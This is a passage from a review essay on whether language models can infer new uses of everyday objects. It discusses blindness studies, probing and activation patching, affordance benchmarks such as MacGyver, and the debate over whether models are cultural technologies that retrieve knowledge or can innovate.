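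That last point comes from Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), whose study in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* is closer to affordances. They asked 19 people blind from birth, 59 sighted people and GPT-4 how many colors manufactured objects were likely to have. The objects came in 30 pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit candies and painkillers. In each pair, having many colors would help one object serve its purpose but would be pointless or distracting on the other.

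Blind people's estimates agreed fairly well with those of sighted people, with an average correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.72 between two sighted groups. The blind people's estimates also correlated at 0.82 with separate ratings of how much color helps each object's function. One blind participant explained that colors in a fairy tale book "grab a kid's attention". These people were inferring what an object looks like from what it is for. To work out a new use, a model has to infer what an object could be used for from its physical features, but both inferences depend on knowing how function and physical features are connected.

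GPT-4's estimates correlated at 0.5 on average with those of blind people and with those of sighted people. When the researchers compared only the differences within each pair, GPT-4 agreed with blind people (0.60) but not significantly with sighted people (0.23). One would expect this if GPT-4 and blind people had both learned about colorfulness from language, though Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether GPT-4 reasons from function or draws on a huge store of remembered text. GPT-4's explanations don't help much to settle this, since it justified one answer about instruction manuals with the words "Most I've seen".

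The standard reply to evidence from blindness is that blind people still touch and handle things. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025) asked blind and sighted people to convey words through silent gestures. Blind people produced gestures less often than sighted people for animals and for objects too big to handle, but not for objects that people can hold, such as bananas, which they knew how to peel from experience.

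Some critics of the text view find the reply convincing, with good reason. A blind person has held coins and knows how thin and hard they are, and even someone who has never touched a rhino has felt legs, horns and rough skin. Harnad's account allows for this, since a learner with a grounded stock of words can learn about zebras from a description. The studies of blindness therefore show that language can carry detailed information about things a person has never perceived, but not that it could do so for a learner who has perceived nothing.

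### Reading a property off a hidden vector

Researchers can examine what a language model computes internally. At each layer, the model computes a hidden vector for every token, typically a list of a few thousand numbers. To find out whether the vector for "coin" contains information about rigidity, researchers train a probe on the vectors for the names of many objects that people have labeled rigid or soft, then test the probe on other objects.

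The usual probe is linear. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives its formula as

logits = Wh + b

where h is the hidden vector, and training sets the weights W and the constant b. For a yes-or-no property, W is a single row of weights and the result is a single score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that vectors have only three entries, that W is (0.5, −1, 2) and that b is −0.5. If "coin" has the vector (2, 0, 1), its score is 1 + 0 + 2 − 0.5 = 2.5. If "shirt" has the vector (1, 2, 0), its score is 0.5 − 2 + 0 − 0.5 = −2. A positive score means "rigid", so the probe gets both right. The weights also define a direction in the space of vectors, and moving a vector along that direction makes it look more rigid to the probe.

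Researchers keep the probe this simple because a powerful one could learn the answers itself. It could memorize that the vector for "coin" goes with "rigid", even if nothing in the vector has to do with rigidity. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a *control task* to detect this. They assign every word a random label, keep that label wherever the word appears, and train the same kind of probe to predict it. The labels are unrelated to what the model has learned about the words, so the probe can succeed only by memorizing. A score of 90 percent on the real property is little evidence that the vectors make it easy to read if the probe also scores 88 percent on random labels, but they probably do if it scores only 55.

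The control task can't rule out that a probe relies on word associations. When the test objects are new to the probe, memorized labels don't help, so the probe will fail the control task, as it should. But it could still label a spanner rigid because "spanner" appears near similar words to "hammer". Researchers can check for this by training the same probe on older word vectors, which contain only such associations.

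Barenholtz made this comparison for places. Probes on Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023, explained about 87 percent of the variance in coordinates, well above the 50 to 59 percent for averaged word vectors. But assigning every place the average location for its country explains 96 percent or more. Within countries, the probe on Llama-2 ordered places only weakly from south to north (a correlation of 0.35), though the word vectors hardly ordered them at all (0.06). When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the fitting, probes on every kind of vector did worse there than a single guess at the average location.

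A probe for size can score well just by separating vehicles from cutlery. Turning a screw with a coin depends on a finer comparison between things of similar kinds and sizes, namely whether the coin is thinner than the slot. *How Deep is Love in LLMs' Hearts?* (2025) trained probes to tell whether words stand for something big or small, and got higher accuracy from models that also learn from images than from text-only ones. That suggests that text leaves out something about size, but the distinction between big and small is coarse. Testing how well the probes rank objects of the same kind would be more informative.

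Barenholtz's result strengthens the claim that text carries the information, since even a simple record of word associations contains a good part of it. For the same reason, being able to read a property out of a model is weaker evidence that the model has built something like a map.

### From objects to uses, and from uses to properties

Forbes and colleagues, who were among the first to apply this kind of test to affordances, collected two sets of human judgments. For the *abstract* dataset, people saw only the names of 514 objects and judged which of 50 properties, such as "squishy" or "expensive", each object has. For the *situated* dataset, people judged 1,024 objects in photographs, because a glass bottle and a plastic shampoo bottle have different properties. These people also chose from a list of 504 verbs the actions that came to mind for each photographed object.

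The researchers then took vectors from four models of the time, including BERT, and trained a small network on them to predict whether two words go together. This network has a hidden layer, which makes it slightly more powerful than a linear probe. It had to match objects with properties, objects with affordances, and affordances with properties. In the last task, it might be given that people wear, lace up and kick off something, and have to predict what that thing is like without being told that it is a boot.

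These are the scores on the situated dataset. F1 combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of true pairs the model finds, and a perfect score is 1.

| Task | Most common answer | Best model | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object and property | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Object and affordance | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Affordance and property | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.40 |

Forbes and colleagues concluded that the models were good at guessing what people do with an object (recall, in this report's terms) but could not connect its uses to its properties (property inference). They argued that text often mentions people wearing boots but rarely connects wearing something with its properties.

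The table supports this, but not very clearly. The models match people on affordances, but so does a rule that always gives the most common answer for each affordance. On the link between uses and properties, the best model is not far behind the person, who also does badly. The gap is large only when each property or affordance is scored separately and the scores are averaged. Averaging over properties gives 0.17 for the model and 0.67 for the person, and averaging over affordances gives 0.31 and 0.65. But the human figures come from one expert's answers to 50 items, so averages over so many categories rest on very little data. The task also involves some guesswork, because knowing that people ride something doesn't tell you whether it is expensive.

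Another problem is that the "affordances" in this study are conventional uses. The researchers defined affordances as the actions that people take with an object, and their annotators chose the first few that came to mind. Nobody had to notice an unconventional use, such as hammering in a tent peg with a boot.

The more useful finding may be that the best model was best at connecting uses to functional properties, such as whether people cook with the thing, and generally worst at connecting them to perceptual ones, such as whether it is smooth. A model would need those perceptual properties to work out a new use. How often a word appears in text made no clear difference, so Forbes and colleagues inferred that only new designs, and not more data, would help. That prediction now looks wrong. *Reasoning about Affordances* (2025) found that later language models make sophisticated judgments about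 uses, largely from knowledge of materials and shapes. It also warns that having a lot of causal knowledge isn't the same as being able to work out new causal knowledge.

### Sitting on table salt

TEXT2AFFORD, a 2024 dataset by Adak and colleagues, covers objects as they appear in particular sentences, because a word like "apple" can refer to a fruit that a person can roll or to a logo that they can't. It has 2,368 pairs of a sentence and an object. For each pair, three annotators judged 15 possible actions, including grasping, lifting, throwing, sitting on, pouring from and writing with. Some judgments were harder than they look, and some annotators asked, for example, whether kittens count as throwable.

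The researchers tested some models by comparing the scores they gave to the 15 actions, and others by asking for a yes or no about each action. Versions of RoBERTa and BART that had been trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another reached accuracies of 0.64 and 0.65 without any training on this task. Among the models that answered yes or no, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) scored 0.41, Falcon-40B 0.43 and Llama-3-8B 0.36. Untrained human annotators reached an accuracy of 0.88.

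RoBERTa's higher score doesn't show that it learned more about affordances than ChatGPT, because the scoring rule puts models that answer yes or no at a disadvantage. An action that fits the object counts as correct only if it scores higher than every action that doesn't fit. A model that answers yes or no can give each action only a 1 or a 0, so if it wrongly says yes to one action, that answer ties with all its right ones and none of them counts. A model that gives graded scores can avoid these ties. The 88 percent for people is also hard to compare with the models' scores unless it was calculated by the same rule.

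One comparison between models with and without images is more direct than the others, because one version of InstructBLIP is built on FLAN-T5-XXL, a text-only model that the team also tested. FLAN-T5-XXL scored 0.33, while that version of InstructBLIP scored 0.39 with photographs that matched the sentence and 0.45 with artificial pictures. Images seem to have helped, although InstructBLIP also had extra training besides the pictures.

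Fine-tuning on 124 examples raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.77 when the researchers started from its ordinary word predictions. So few examples can't have taught the model what hundreds of new objects are like. The model may already have had most of that information and learned from the examples how to use it for the task. But the examples may also have taught it that some actions, such as lifting and grasping, suit far more objects than others do, which requires no knowledge of any particular object.

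The errors are more informative than the scores. For "table salt", one model's top prediction was that a person can sit on it. For "the window sill", a model suggested looking through it. Similarity transfer predicts these mistakes, since the models applied the usual actions for "table" and "window" to the salt and the sill. A model that inferred uses from properties would not predict that a person can sit on a small amount of salt.

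### Why comparisons with people disagree

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models' ratings of about 4,400 words with existing ratings from more than 4,000 people. Some questions had no direct connection with the senses, such as how exciting a thing is. Others asked how much people experience it by smelling it, or through actions of the torso. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini, mostly 2023 versions. When the researchers asked a model about "your" experience, the reply was that it had no body, so they asked what human beings experience instead.

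The researchers checked whether a model agreed with individual people about as well as people agree with each other. A model did so in 16 of 28 comparisons on the general questions, 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on bodily action. All six successes on the senses and bodily action came from GPT-4.

Xu and colleagues suggest that this is partly because GPT-4 had learned from images. GPT-4 improved more on GPT-3.5 in dimensions that people associate more closely with vision, and the strength of this association explained 70 percent of the variation in the improvement. For Gemini and PaLM, the figure was 26 percent. But GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed comparably to GPT-4, which counts against the idea that GPT-4 needed images to do as well as it did.

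Hauptman and colleagues describe the version of GPT-4 they used as trained exclusively on text, while Xu and colleagues class GPT-4 as trained on text and images. If the version Hauptman and colleagues used was also trained on images, its agreement with blind people is weaker evidence about what text alone can teach.

The questions about bodily action also test knowledge of affordances only indirectly. Someone could know which screws a coin can turn without knowing how much people experience coins with their torsos. Xu and colleagues ran one check that comes closer, using separate ratings of how much a thing involves grasping. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.88, compared with 0.66 for the original question about hands and arms. They chose to run such checks on dimensions where the models were already doing well, so 0.88 isn't typical of bodily action, but the gap shows how much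 the result can depend on the wording of a question.

Newer models do better on ratings. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, had 21 models rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, including color, touch and movement. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's, against an estimated ceiling of 0.89, and larger models tended to do better. The team also gave the same models abstract nouns and asked them to list whatever came to mind. On this task, the best correlation with the kinds of properties people list was only 0.37, against a ceiling of about 0.97, and size didn't reliably help. The models gave more word associations and fewer feelings than people did.

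A model can answer questions about the senses well and still not mention them unprompted. This explains part of the disagreement between studies, because a researcher who asks for ratings will find more physical knowledge than one who waits for the model to bring it up. However, *The Grounding Gap* used abstract words like "justice" for its lists, and people may describe a concrete object such as a coin in much the same way as a model does.

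In another method, people pick the odd one out of three things. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) describes a large collection of such choices about photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. Whether two objects go together depends on the third. A tomato goes with milk if the third object is a table, because tomatoes and milk are both food, but perhaps not if it is wine, because milk and wine are both drinks. From enough choices, a program can work out a vector for each object, placing objects close together if people rarely separate them.

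*Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) did the same with GPT-3's choices, deriving a vector of three numbers for each item. Distances between these vectors explained 80 percent of the variance in distances derived from people's choices. The paper nevertheless concluded that the model's concepts, unlike people's, are not consistent from one task to another. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) instead used vectors from inside language models to predict people's choices. Their accuracy was below roughly 68 percent, the maximum that disagreement among people would allow.

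Such studies measure overall similarity, which a model can get nearly right while missing a particular affordance. Almost anyone shown a coin, a banknote and a screwdriver would pick the screwdriver as the odd one out. Even someone who regularly opens battery compartments with a coin would do so, so the choice doesn't show whether a person knows that a coin can turn a screw.

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) found that even small Llama-3 models capture the attributes that organize animals, plants and food, and that larger models improve more on abstract categories. Xu and colleagues found that models struggle with the bodily side of concepts. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they involve different kinds of knowledge. Knowing that ducks lay eggs and live in water means knowing what kind of thing a duck is, and people blind from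 birth do well at that too. Rating how much people use their legs to experience a duck is a different task. Neither result gives much evidence about whether a model can tell if an unfamiliar object would fit a slot.

### When a readable property makes a difference

A probe can find a property that a model never uses. The vector for "coin" might contain its size and material, learned from predicting many kinds of sentences, while the answer to "What could I turn this screw with?" comes entirely from a stored list of tools. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) states more generally that probing reveals what information is present in a model but not whether the model uses it for prediction. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (2026) makes a similar point about robot models, where a probe may be able to read a physical property even though that property contributes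 nothing to how far apart the model places different objects.

To find out whether the property matters, researchers have to change it inside the model and see whether the answer changes. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) calls this causal probing. In one version, *activation patching*, researchers start with two questions that differ in one word, such as whether a metal coin can turn a screw and whether a chocolate coin can turn a screw. They run the model on both, then run it again on the metal coin question, but replace the hidden vector for "coin" with the one from the chocolate coin question. If the answer changes to no, something in that vector affects the answer.

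That something could be softness, but it could also be sweetness or a general association with Christmas. A narrower test moves the vector only along the direction that the probe reads as rigidity, then moves it equally far in random directions to check whether any change of that size would have the same effect. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this approach for sentences such as "the watch is to the right of the radio". It trains probes to read the relation between the two objects, then intervenes along the directions the probes learned.

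Even a direction that a probe reads well may have only a limited effect. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) examined physics questions in which a distracting cue lowers a model's confidence. Switching off four attention heads, small components that move information between tokens, more than reversed the drop, and one head accounted for nearly all of this effect. Random disturbances of equal size had almost no effect. The researchers also took the direction a probe used to read sensitivity to the cue and added it on questions where the model had been stable. The model became more sensitive, but only 37 percent of these questions crossed the threshold for sensitivity, even at twice the probe's own scale, so the readable direction was only part of the cause. Timing may also matter. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) argues that internal representations become readable before they start to affect what a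 model does.

*The Grounding Gap* comes closest to an intervention on physical knowledge. It identifies internal features in Google's Gemma models that track dimensions such as sensory and motor experience. Strengthening a feature made the model list more properties of the matching kind, so these features influence what the model writes. But a model that mentions touch more often has not necessarily changed its judgment about what an object can do.

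No published study seems to have taken that last step with a text-only model, by changing its internal representation of an object's rigidity or thickness and checking whether its answer about a use changes. If making a coin "softer" inside the model changed its answer about the screw from yes to no but didn't affect its answer about buying bread, that would be strong evidence for property inference. If both answers changed, the intervention would probably have damaged the model's representation of a coin in general. If neither changed, the probe might have detected information about rigidity that the model doesn't use to decide what the coin can do.

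## The view that models pass on known uses but do not find new ones

A model could contain a great deal of information about rigidity and thickness and still suggest only uses that people have already written down. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), three psychologists at Berkeley, expect roughly this. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, they describe language models as *cultural technologies*, like writing, print and libraries, which give people access to what other people know. A library may contain the tip about opening a battery compartment with a coin, but somebody had to think of it before anyone could write it down.

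Yiu and colleagues argue that people learn partly by copying others and partly by acting on the world and changing their minds when the results are not what they expected. Children copy a lot, sometimes even steps that do not affect the result, but they also experiment. Training a model to predict text rewards it for matching what people write, whether or not it is true, so Yiu and colleagues think this training supports copying but not discovery.

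Yiu and colleagues think models do more than repeat sentences and are good at interpolation, which means making inferences that stay within what people already know. For example, someone who knows that a two-foot ladder reaches one shelf can infer that a taller ladder will reach a higher one. They use "innovation" to mean extrapolating to cases very different from those that anyone has observed or described. It is hard to say in advance where interpolation ends and extrapolation begins. Turning a screw with a coin looks like extrapolation to someone who thinks of coins as money, but like interpolation to someone who thinks of them as thin metal discs.

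Gopnik has defended the view since then. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, compare the models to markets and bureaucracies, which also condense what many people know. They expect models to be least accurate in situations that are rare in the training data or entirely new, and they don't think making the models larger will turn them into intelligent agents. Shalizi (2025), who co-wrote the paper, calls the models "a new form of information retrieval". In *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (July 2026), Gopnik returns to the theme with stories about a golem, a pot of stone soup and a digital child.

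### Drawing a circle without a compass

Yiu and colleagues tested their view with questions about tools. In one item, someone has to draw a circle without a compass and can use a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. The teapot works because a person can trace around its bottom, even though it is unrelated to compasses. The ruler is associated with compasses but doesn't help draw a circle. *Imitation versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, includes another item about holding a hot cup of coffee without a sleeve. The options are a coffee lid, a plant pot and a succulent, and the plant pot is the right answer.

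The researchers asked 42 children aged three to seven and 30 adults which object goes best with the missing tool, and which object would do the job. They gave the models the same text. Some models changed their answers when the order of the options changed, so the researchers gave each model every item in all six possible orders. Random guessing would score about 33 percent.

| | Goes with the tool (%) | Would do the job (%) |
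|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9 | 95.7 |
| Children | 88.4 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4 | 83.3 | 75.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 73.1 | 58.9 |
| Claude (2023) | 69.9 | 58.2 |
| FLAN-T5-XXL | 74.8 | 45.7 |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9 | 8.9 |

The bottom row fits what one would expect from a model that relies on which words occur together. The older OpenAI model text-davinci-003 chose the useful object far less often than it would have by guessing, presumably because it kept choosing the ruler and its equivalents.

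GPT-4 doesn't fit this explanation nearly as well, since it chose the useful object three times out of four. It scored 9.3 points below the children, but that gap is uncertain. The standard errors are 3.17 points for the children and 4.27 for GPT-4, so the standard error of the difference is

√(3.17² + 4.27²) ≈ 5.3 points

The gap is about 1.7 times this, and researchers usually want a ratio of about two before they call a difference significant. This calculation is rough, because the children's error probably reflects differences among children, while the model's error probably reflects differences among questions. GPT-4 was clearly worse than adults, but the children were also 10.5 points behind them, and nobody concludes from this that children can't find new uses for things.

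The same paper describes a more direct test of discovery, using a virtual machine that lights up when someone puts certain blocks, called blickets, on it. Sometimes one block is enough, and sometimes it takes a combination. Four-year-olds played with the machine and worked out which blocks were blickets. The researchers then described the children's trials in words to ChatGPT and to Google's PaLM and LaMDA, and these models did not find the rule. Recalling what blocks are usually for doesn't help anyone find it. However, unlike the children, the models couldn't choose what to try next. The rule also differs from the usefulness of a teapot, which follows from its shape, because the rule can be found only by trial.

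### Twenty new tasks

Magnus Gjerde, Vanessa Cheung and David Lagnado replied with two experiments in *Reasoning about Affordances*. They wrote 20 new tasks so that models would not have seen them in training, and made the choice harder. Each task has four options: one object that would work but has little to do with the usual tool, two decoys that people use in similar contexts to the tool, and one irrelevant object.

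For example, one task is to transport water without a glass, using a swimming cap, a plate, a fork or rubber bands. To solve it by property inference, one lists what the job needs and checks each object against the list:

| | Swimming cap | Plate | Fork | Rubber bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't soak up water | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Can form a deep hollow | yes, upside down | no | no | no |
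| A person can carry it without spilling | yes, with care | hardly | no | no |
| Usually found near a glass | no | yes | yes | no |

The last row has nothing to do with the job, but a model that goes by association would rely on it and choose the plate or the fork. A glass is also rigid and transparent, but neither property matters here, so the cap's floppiness does not count against it.

When the researchers asked the models to assess each object before choosing, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, chose the swimming cap every time and GPT-3.5 only 10 percent of the time. In one answer, GPT-3.5 rejected the cap because "it is designed to keep water out rather than hold it in". That answer contains the relevant fact, since a material that keeps water out of a cap will also keep water in when someone turns the cap over. In another task, a wig is the best substitute for a broom. GPT-3.5 never chose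 the wig and rejected it as "a hair accessory and not a cleaning tool", but what an object was designed for doesn't settle what it can do. GPT-4o compared the strands of the wig to bristles and chose it every time.

In the first experiment, 100 people in the UK averaged just under 86 percent. GPT-4o scored 12 to 14 points lower when it had to name an object without explaining. When it assessed each object first, it scored 85 percent, which was not significantly different from people's score. Yiu and colleagues had not tried this kind of prompt, so the scores they reported may understate what GPT-4 could do. GPT-3.5 averaged 47 points below people across all settings.

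People and GPT-4o may have solved the tasks in different ways, even though their scores were equal. When asked about their method, 65 percent of the people said they pictured the scene, 23 percent said they thought about the objects' properties, and 12 percent said they used intuition.

GPT-4o also did very badly at choosing a tool to cut a cucumber into cubes without a kitchen knife, a task that 80 percent of people got right. The answer is a ruler, but both GPT models usually chose a peeler and rejected the ruler as not sharp enough. A ruler isn't sharp enough to cut most things, but its edge is thin and hard enough for a cucumber. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that this may be difficult to learn without handling such objects. People also rarely write down such details. One task is not much evidence, but the embodied view predicts this kind of failure.

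### More options, and pictures instead of names

The second experiment had 296 new participants and added two models from Anthropic, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some participants saw nine options instead of four, with four decoys and four irrelevant objects. Others saw photographs of the original four objects instead of their names. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. "Step by step" means the model assessed each object before choosing, and a dash marks a combination the researchers did not test.

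| | Four names | Nine names | Four pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.2 | 79.1 | 85.3 |
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 71.0 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 86.0 | – | 83.0 |
| Claude 3.5 | 75.3 | 65.3 | 47.3 |
| Claude 3.5, step by step | 81.0 | – | 59.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.7 | 35.3 | – |
| GPT-3.5, step by step | 52.3 | – | – |
| Claude 3 | 51.0 | 32.3 | – |
| Claude 3, step by step | 55.0 | – | – |

Extra options lowered every score, but some of the drop would happen even if the options confused nobody, because a lucky guess is less likely among nine objects than among four. Suppose someone knows the answer to a share k of the tasks and guesses on the rest. With n options, the expected score s is k + (1 − k)/n, which gives

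k = (s − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

When the number of options rises from four to nine, k falls from 0.75 to 0.67 for GPT-4o and by almost the same amount for people, from 0.84 to 0.76. For GPT-3.5 it hardly changes, from 0.29 to 0.27. The formula is crude, since people and models are more likely to choose a decoy than to guess at random. But the results support the researchers' conclusion that the extra decoys affected GPT-4o about as much as they affected people.

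GPT-4o did as well with pictures as with names, while Claude 3.5 scored 28 points lower with pictures. Claude 3.5 had solved most of the same tasks in words, so it probably struggled to get the relevant information from the pictures rather than to work out what the objects can do.

Some of the errors are also debatable. The researchers count a table tennis racket as the right substitute for a spade and a rake as a wrong one, but a gardener might choose the rake. Such disagreements may account for part of the 12 percent that people got "wrong".

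### Choosing a use and coming up with one

In both sets of tests, a researcher had already found the new use. The person or model only had to recognize it among a few options, which is much easier than looking around a kitchen and thinking of the teapot. This equally weakens the evidence that GPT-4o and the children can invent new uses. Yiu and colleagues chose the easier task because, as they acknowledge, young children find it difficult to build a new tool from scratch.

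Noticing that a tool would help may be another separate skill. *Lomekwi* (2026) let models decide whether to make a tool, and larger models often recognized fewer opportunities to do so than smaller ones. The tools were software and moves in a game, though, so the result may not apply to physical objects.

*MacGyver* (Tian, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test in which models have to come up with a use themselves. It contains 1,683 household and outdoor problems. GPT-4 drafted each problem and then made it harder by ruling out an earlier solution and adding useless objects, and people checked the results. They judged 1,306 of the problems solvable, and 82 percent of those require using something in an unconventional way, such as rolling out dough with a wine bottle. The other 377 have no solution, and the correct answer is to say so and explain why.

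GPT-4 gave a workable and efficient solution to 18.9 percent of the solvable problems and an unworkable one to 37.5 percent. Most of the remaining answers were workable but inefficient, or wrongly said that there was no solution. On a sample of 323 problems, some solvable and some not, a randomly chosen answer from a person was correct 65.1 percent of the time. Most of the models were correct 35 to 42 percent of the time. GPT-4 and Claude 2 did better than the other models but worse than people.

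The details give Yiu and colleagues only mixed support. When the researchers averaged over several attempts at each problem, people were slightly worse than GPT-4 at producing a solution that works. Tian and colleagues suspect functional fixedness, which is difficulty in using an object in a new way because its usual use is in mind. People did better overall because GPT-4 rarely recognized that a problem had no solution. That is a failing, but a different one from being unable to find new uses. The way the team made the problems may also have put GPT-4 at a disadvantage, if it ruled out the solutions that GPT-4 finds most easily.

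Two of the problems show what people and GPT-4 were each good at. In one, a hotel guest wants to heat leftover pizza and has an iron, foil and an electric kettle, among other things. GPT-4 suggested wrapping the pizza in foil and steaming it over the kettle. People suggested wrapping it in foil and ironing it, which is quicker. In the other, aphids are attacking someone's flowers. People had no idea what to do, while GPT-4 suggested a spray of crushed garlic. Gardeners have long recommended this, so GPT-4 was passing on something people had already found out, as a cultural technology should.

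Tian and colleagues also examined 200 of GPT-4's unworkable solutions. The most common mistake, at 42.4 percent, was using a tool in a way that its properties don't allow, such as stapling duct tape onto broken glasses. When the researchers told GPT-4 to list what each object could be used for before planning, the share of efficient solutions rose by 6.5 percentage points and that of unworkable ones fell by 4.3. Having it check each step afterward cut the share of unworkable solutions by 9.7 points. GPT-4 evidently had some relevant knowledge that it did not use in its first answer.

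#### Later scores

These 2023 results describe models that are now several generations old. In *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 300 of the problems and had a group of AI agents judge the answers. GPT-4o scored 0.82 out of 1 for feasibility, compared with 0.51 for GPT-3.5. Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, scored 0.49 when it answered directly and 0.65 when it reasoned first. Scores for effectiveness were far lower, at 0.21 for GPT-4o and 0.03 for GPT-3.5.

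The version of the judge that agreed well with people ran on GPT-4o, so it may have favored GPT-4o's answers. Tan and colleagues also warn that an AI judge may reject a solution because it is unusual, which is a problem because the test is meant to measure unusual solutions. The scores can't be compared with people's scores from 2023, and no one seems to have published MacGyver scores for the strongest models of 2026.

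Tan and colleagues also measured how varied each model's ideas were. At every step of a solution, they sampled ten possible next steps, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated the entropy of the groups, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of a group. Larger and newer models solved more problems, but their ideas were no more varied. This would fit the view that they have become better at applying what people know without becoming more inventive, although the measure may have had no room to show a difference. All 14 models scored between 1.96 and 2.19. If the logarithms are natural, this is close to the maximum of ln 10 ≈ 2.30, which a model would reach if its ten steps were equally likely and all had different meanings.

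*CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) found that models often pick a plausible object but miss the part and mechanism that would make it work. The paper also reports a test of GPT-4.1-mini on 100 MacGyver problems, in which the prompt spelled out property inference by telling the model to break each object into parts, infer the parts' physical properties and derive possible uses from those. This raised the average feasibility rating only from 3.44 to 3.52 out of 5. Either the model was already doing something similar, or it made mistakes in the inferences themselves, which a list of steps can't correct.

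### Uses that somebody may have written down

An unusual use isn't necessarily a new one. *Trimming the Long-Tail of Visual World Modeling Evaluation* (2026) gives turning a screw with a coin as the sample answer in a prompt that asks a model for unconventional tools. *IDEAFix* (2026) raises doubts about whether high scores on creativity tests in general reflect real ability or test material in the training data. Yiu and colleagues encountered this problem when some models cited the team's earlier articles as the source of their answers about blickets.

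Gjerde and colleagues avoided this by writing new tasks, but that doesn't make the uses new. People have surely written about eating off a frisbee or beating a rug with a tennis racket, and both are correct answers in the test. Sweeping the floor with a wig seems much less likely to appear in anyone's writing. GPT-4o got that item right every time, which recall can't easily explain. Similarity transfer might still explain part of it, since "wig" is close to "hair" and "hair" to "brush".

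Gjerde and colleagues also argue that memory can't be the whole difference between the older and newer models. GPT-3.5 usually named the properties that the job required but failed to apply them to an unfamiliar candidate. For example, it wrote that swimming caps are waterproof but didn't infer that one would therefore do the job. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on what the models wrote, and a model's written explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. The researchers accept that their tests can't show the mechanism, and that the training data probably included many examples of the general pattern of putting familiar objects to unfamiliar uses.

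Yiu and colleagues write that if a model trained only on text can do something, this suggests that the ability can come from imitation. By this rule, GPT-4o's answers would show that nobody needs to innovate to choose the swimming cap. If so, the children's correct answers don't show innovation either. Once models pass the test, it can no longer support the claim that children innovate and models don't.

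### Why new mathematics does not settle the matter

Yiu and colleagues make the broadest form of the claim when they conclude that large language models "are not innovators themselves". That is no longer true of the strongest models. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. Because the construction was new, the AI could not have retrieved it from a library of existing work.

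A defender of the cultural technology view could reply in two ways. One is to say that Yiu and colleagues were describing systems that learn mainly by predicting text, whereas current models also train on reasoning problems with checkable answers. Yiu and colleagues said in 2023 that some systems trained by reinforcement, which learn from the results of their own actions, may come closer to seeking the truth. Farrell and colleagues likewise see no reason in principle why an artificial system couldn't do this one day. A defender who replies this way can still make the claim about learning from text alone, but no longer about the models people now use.

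The other reply is that Yiu and colleagues meant discovery through contact with the external world, which a proof doesn't require. This seems right for objects. The definitions in a mathematical problem contain everything that matters to the answer, and a program can check every step of a formal proof, so a model can try thousands of ideas and find out which ones work. But a description of a kitchen leaves out most of what matters, such as how thin the ruler is and how firm the cucumber is. To learn such things, someone has to measure the ruler or try cutting with it.

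The proofs make it much more plausible that models can combine familiar elements in ways nobody has tried. If a model still fails to find a new use for a ruler, it more likely lacks the relevant facts about rulers and cucumbers than the general ability to go beyond what people have written.

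## How children extend names across objects by shape and function

The children in Yiu and colleagues' tests were good at choosing an object that would do a job, but that doesn't mean they would call it by the same name as the usual tool. English speakers call a chocolate coin a coin because of its shape, although it can't turn a screw as a metal coin can. But people call both a grandfather clock and a digital travel alarm clocks, even though they look very different, presumably because both are for telling the time. Kemler Nelson, O'Neil and Asher (2008) give the clock example in *A Mutually Facilitative Relationship Between Learning Names and Learning Concepts*, where they argue that adults name manufactured objects mainly by their intended function.

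How people name objects matters for language models because a text-only model learns about objects largely through their names. If people give the same name to objects with the same use, a model that relies on names will often be right about use, but if people name objects by shape, a name is a better guide to how an object looks than to what it is used for.

Psychologists use the *novel-name task* to find out which property children use to extend a name to other objects. An experimenter shows a child an unfamiliar object, says something like "This is a dax", and asks which of several other objects is also a dax. One has the same shape as the dax, another does the same job, and in some versions a third has the same color. Children who tend to choose the object with the same shape have a *shape bias*, and those who tend to choose the one that does the same job have a *function bias*. *Conditions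 Under Which Function Information Attenuates Name Extension via Shape* (Truxaw, Krasnow and colleagues, 2006) describes a set of objects in which the named one is a rectangle of felt that cleans glass. A rectangle of sandpaper has the same shape but smooths wood, and a pyramid-shaped sponge looks different but also cleans glass.

Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues explain in *Lessons from the Shape Bias* that using unfamiliar objects keeps any child from starting with an advantage. Researchers also ask which things are alike without naming any of them, to check that the children's answers are specific to names.

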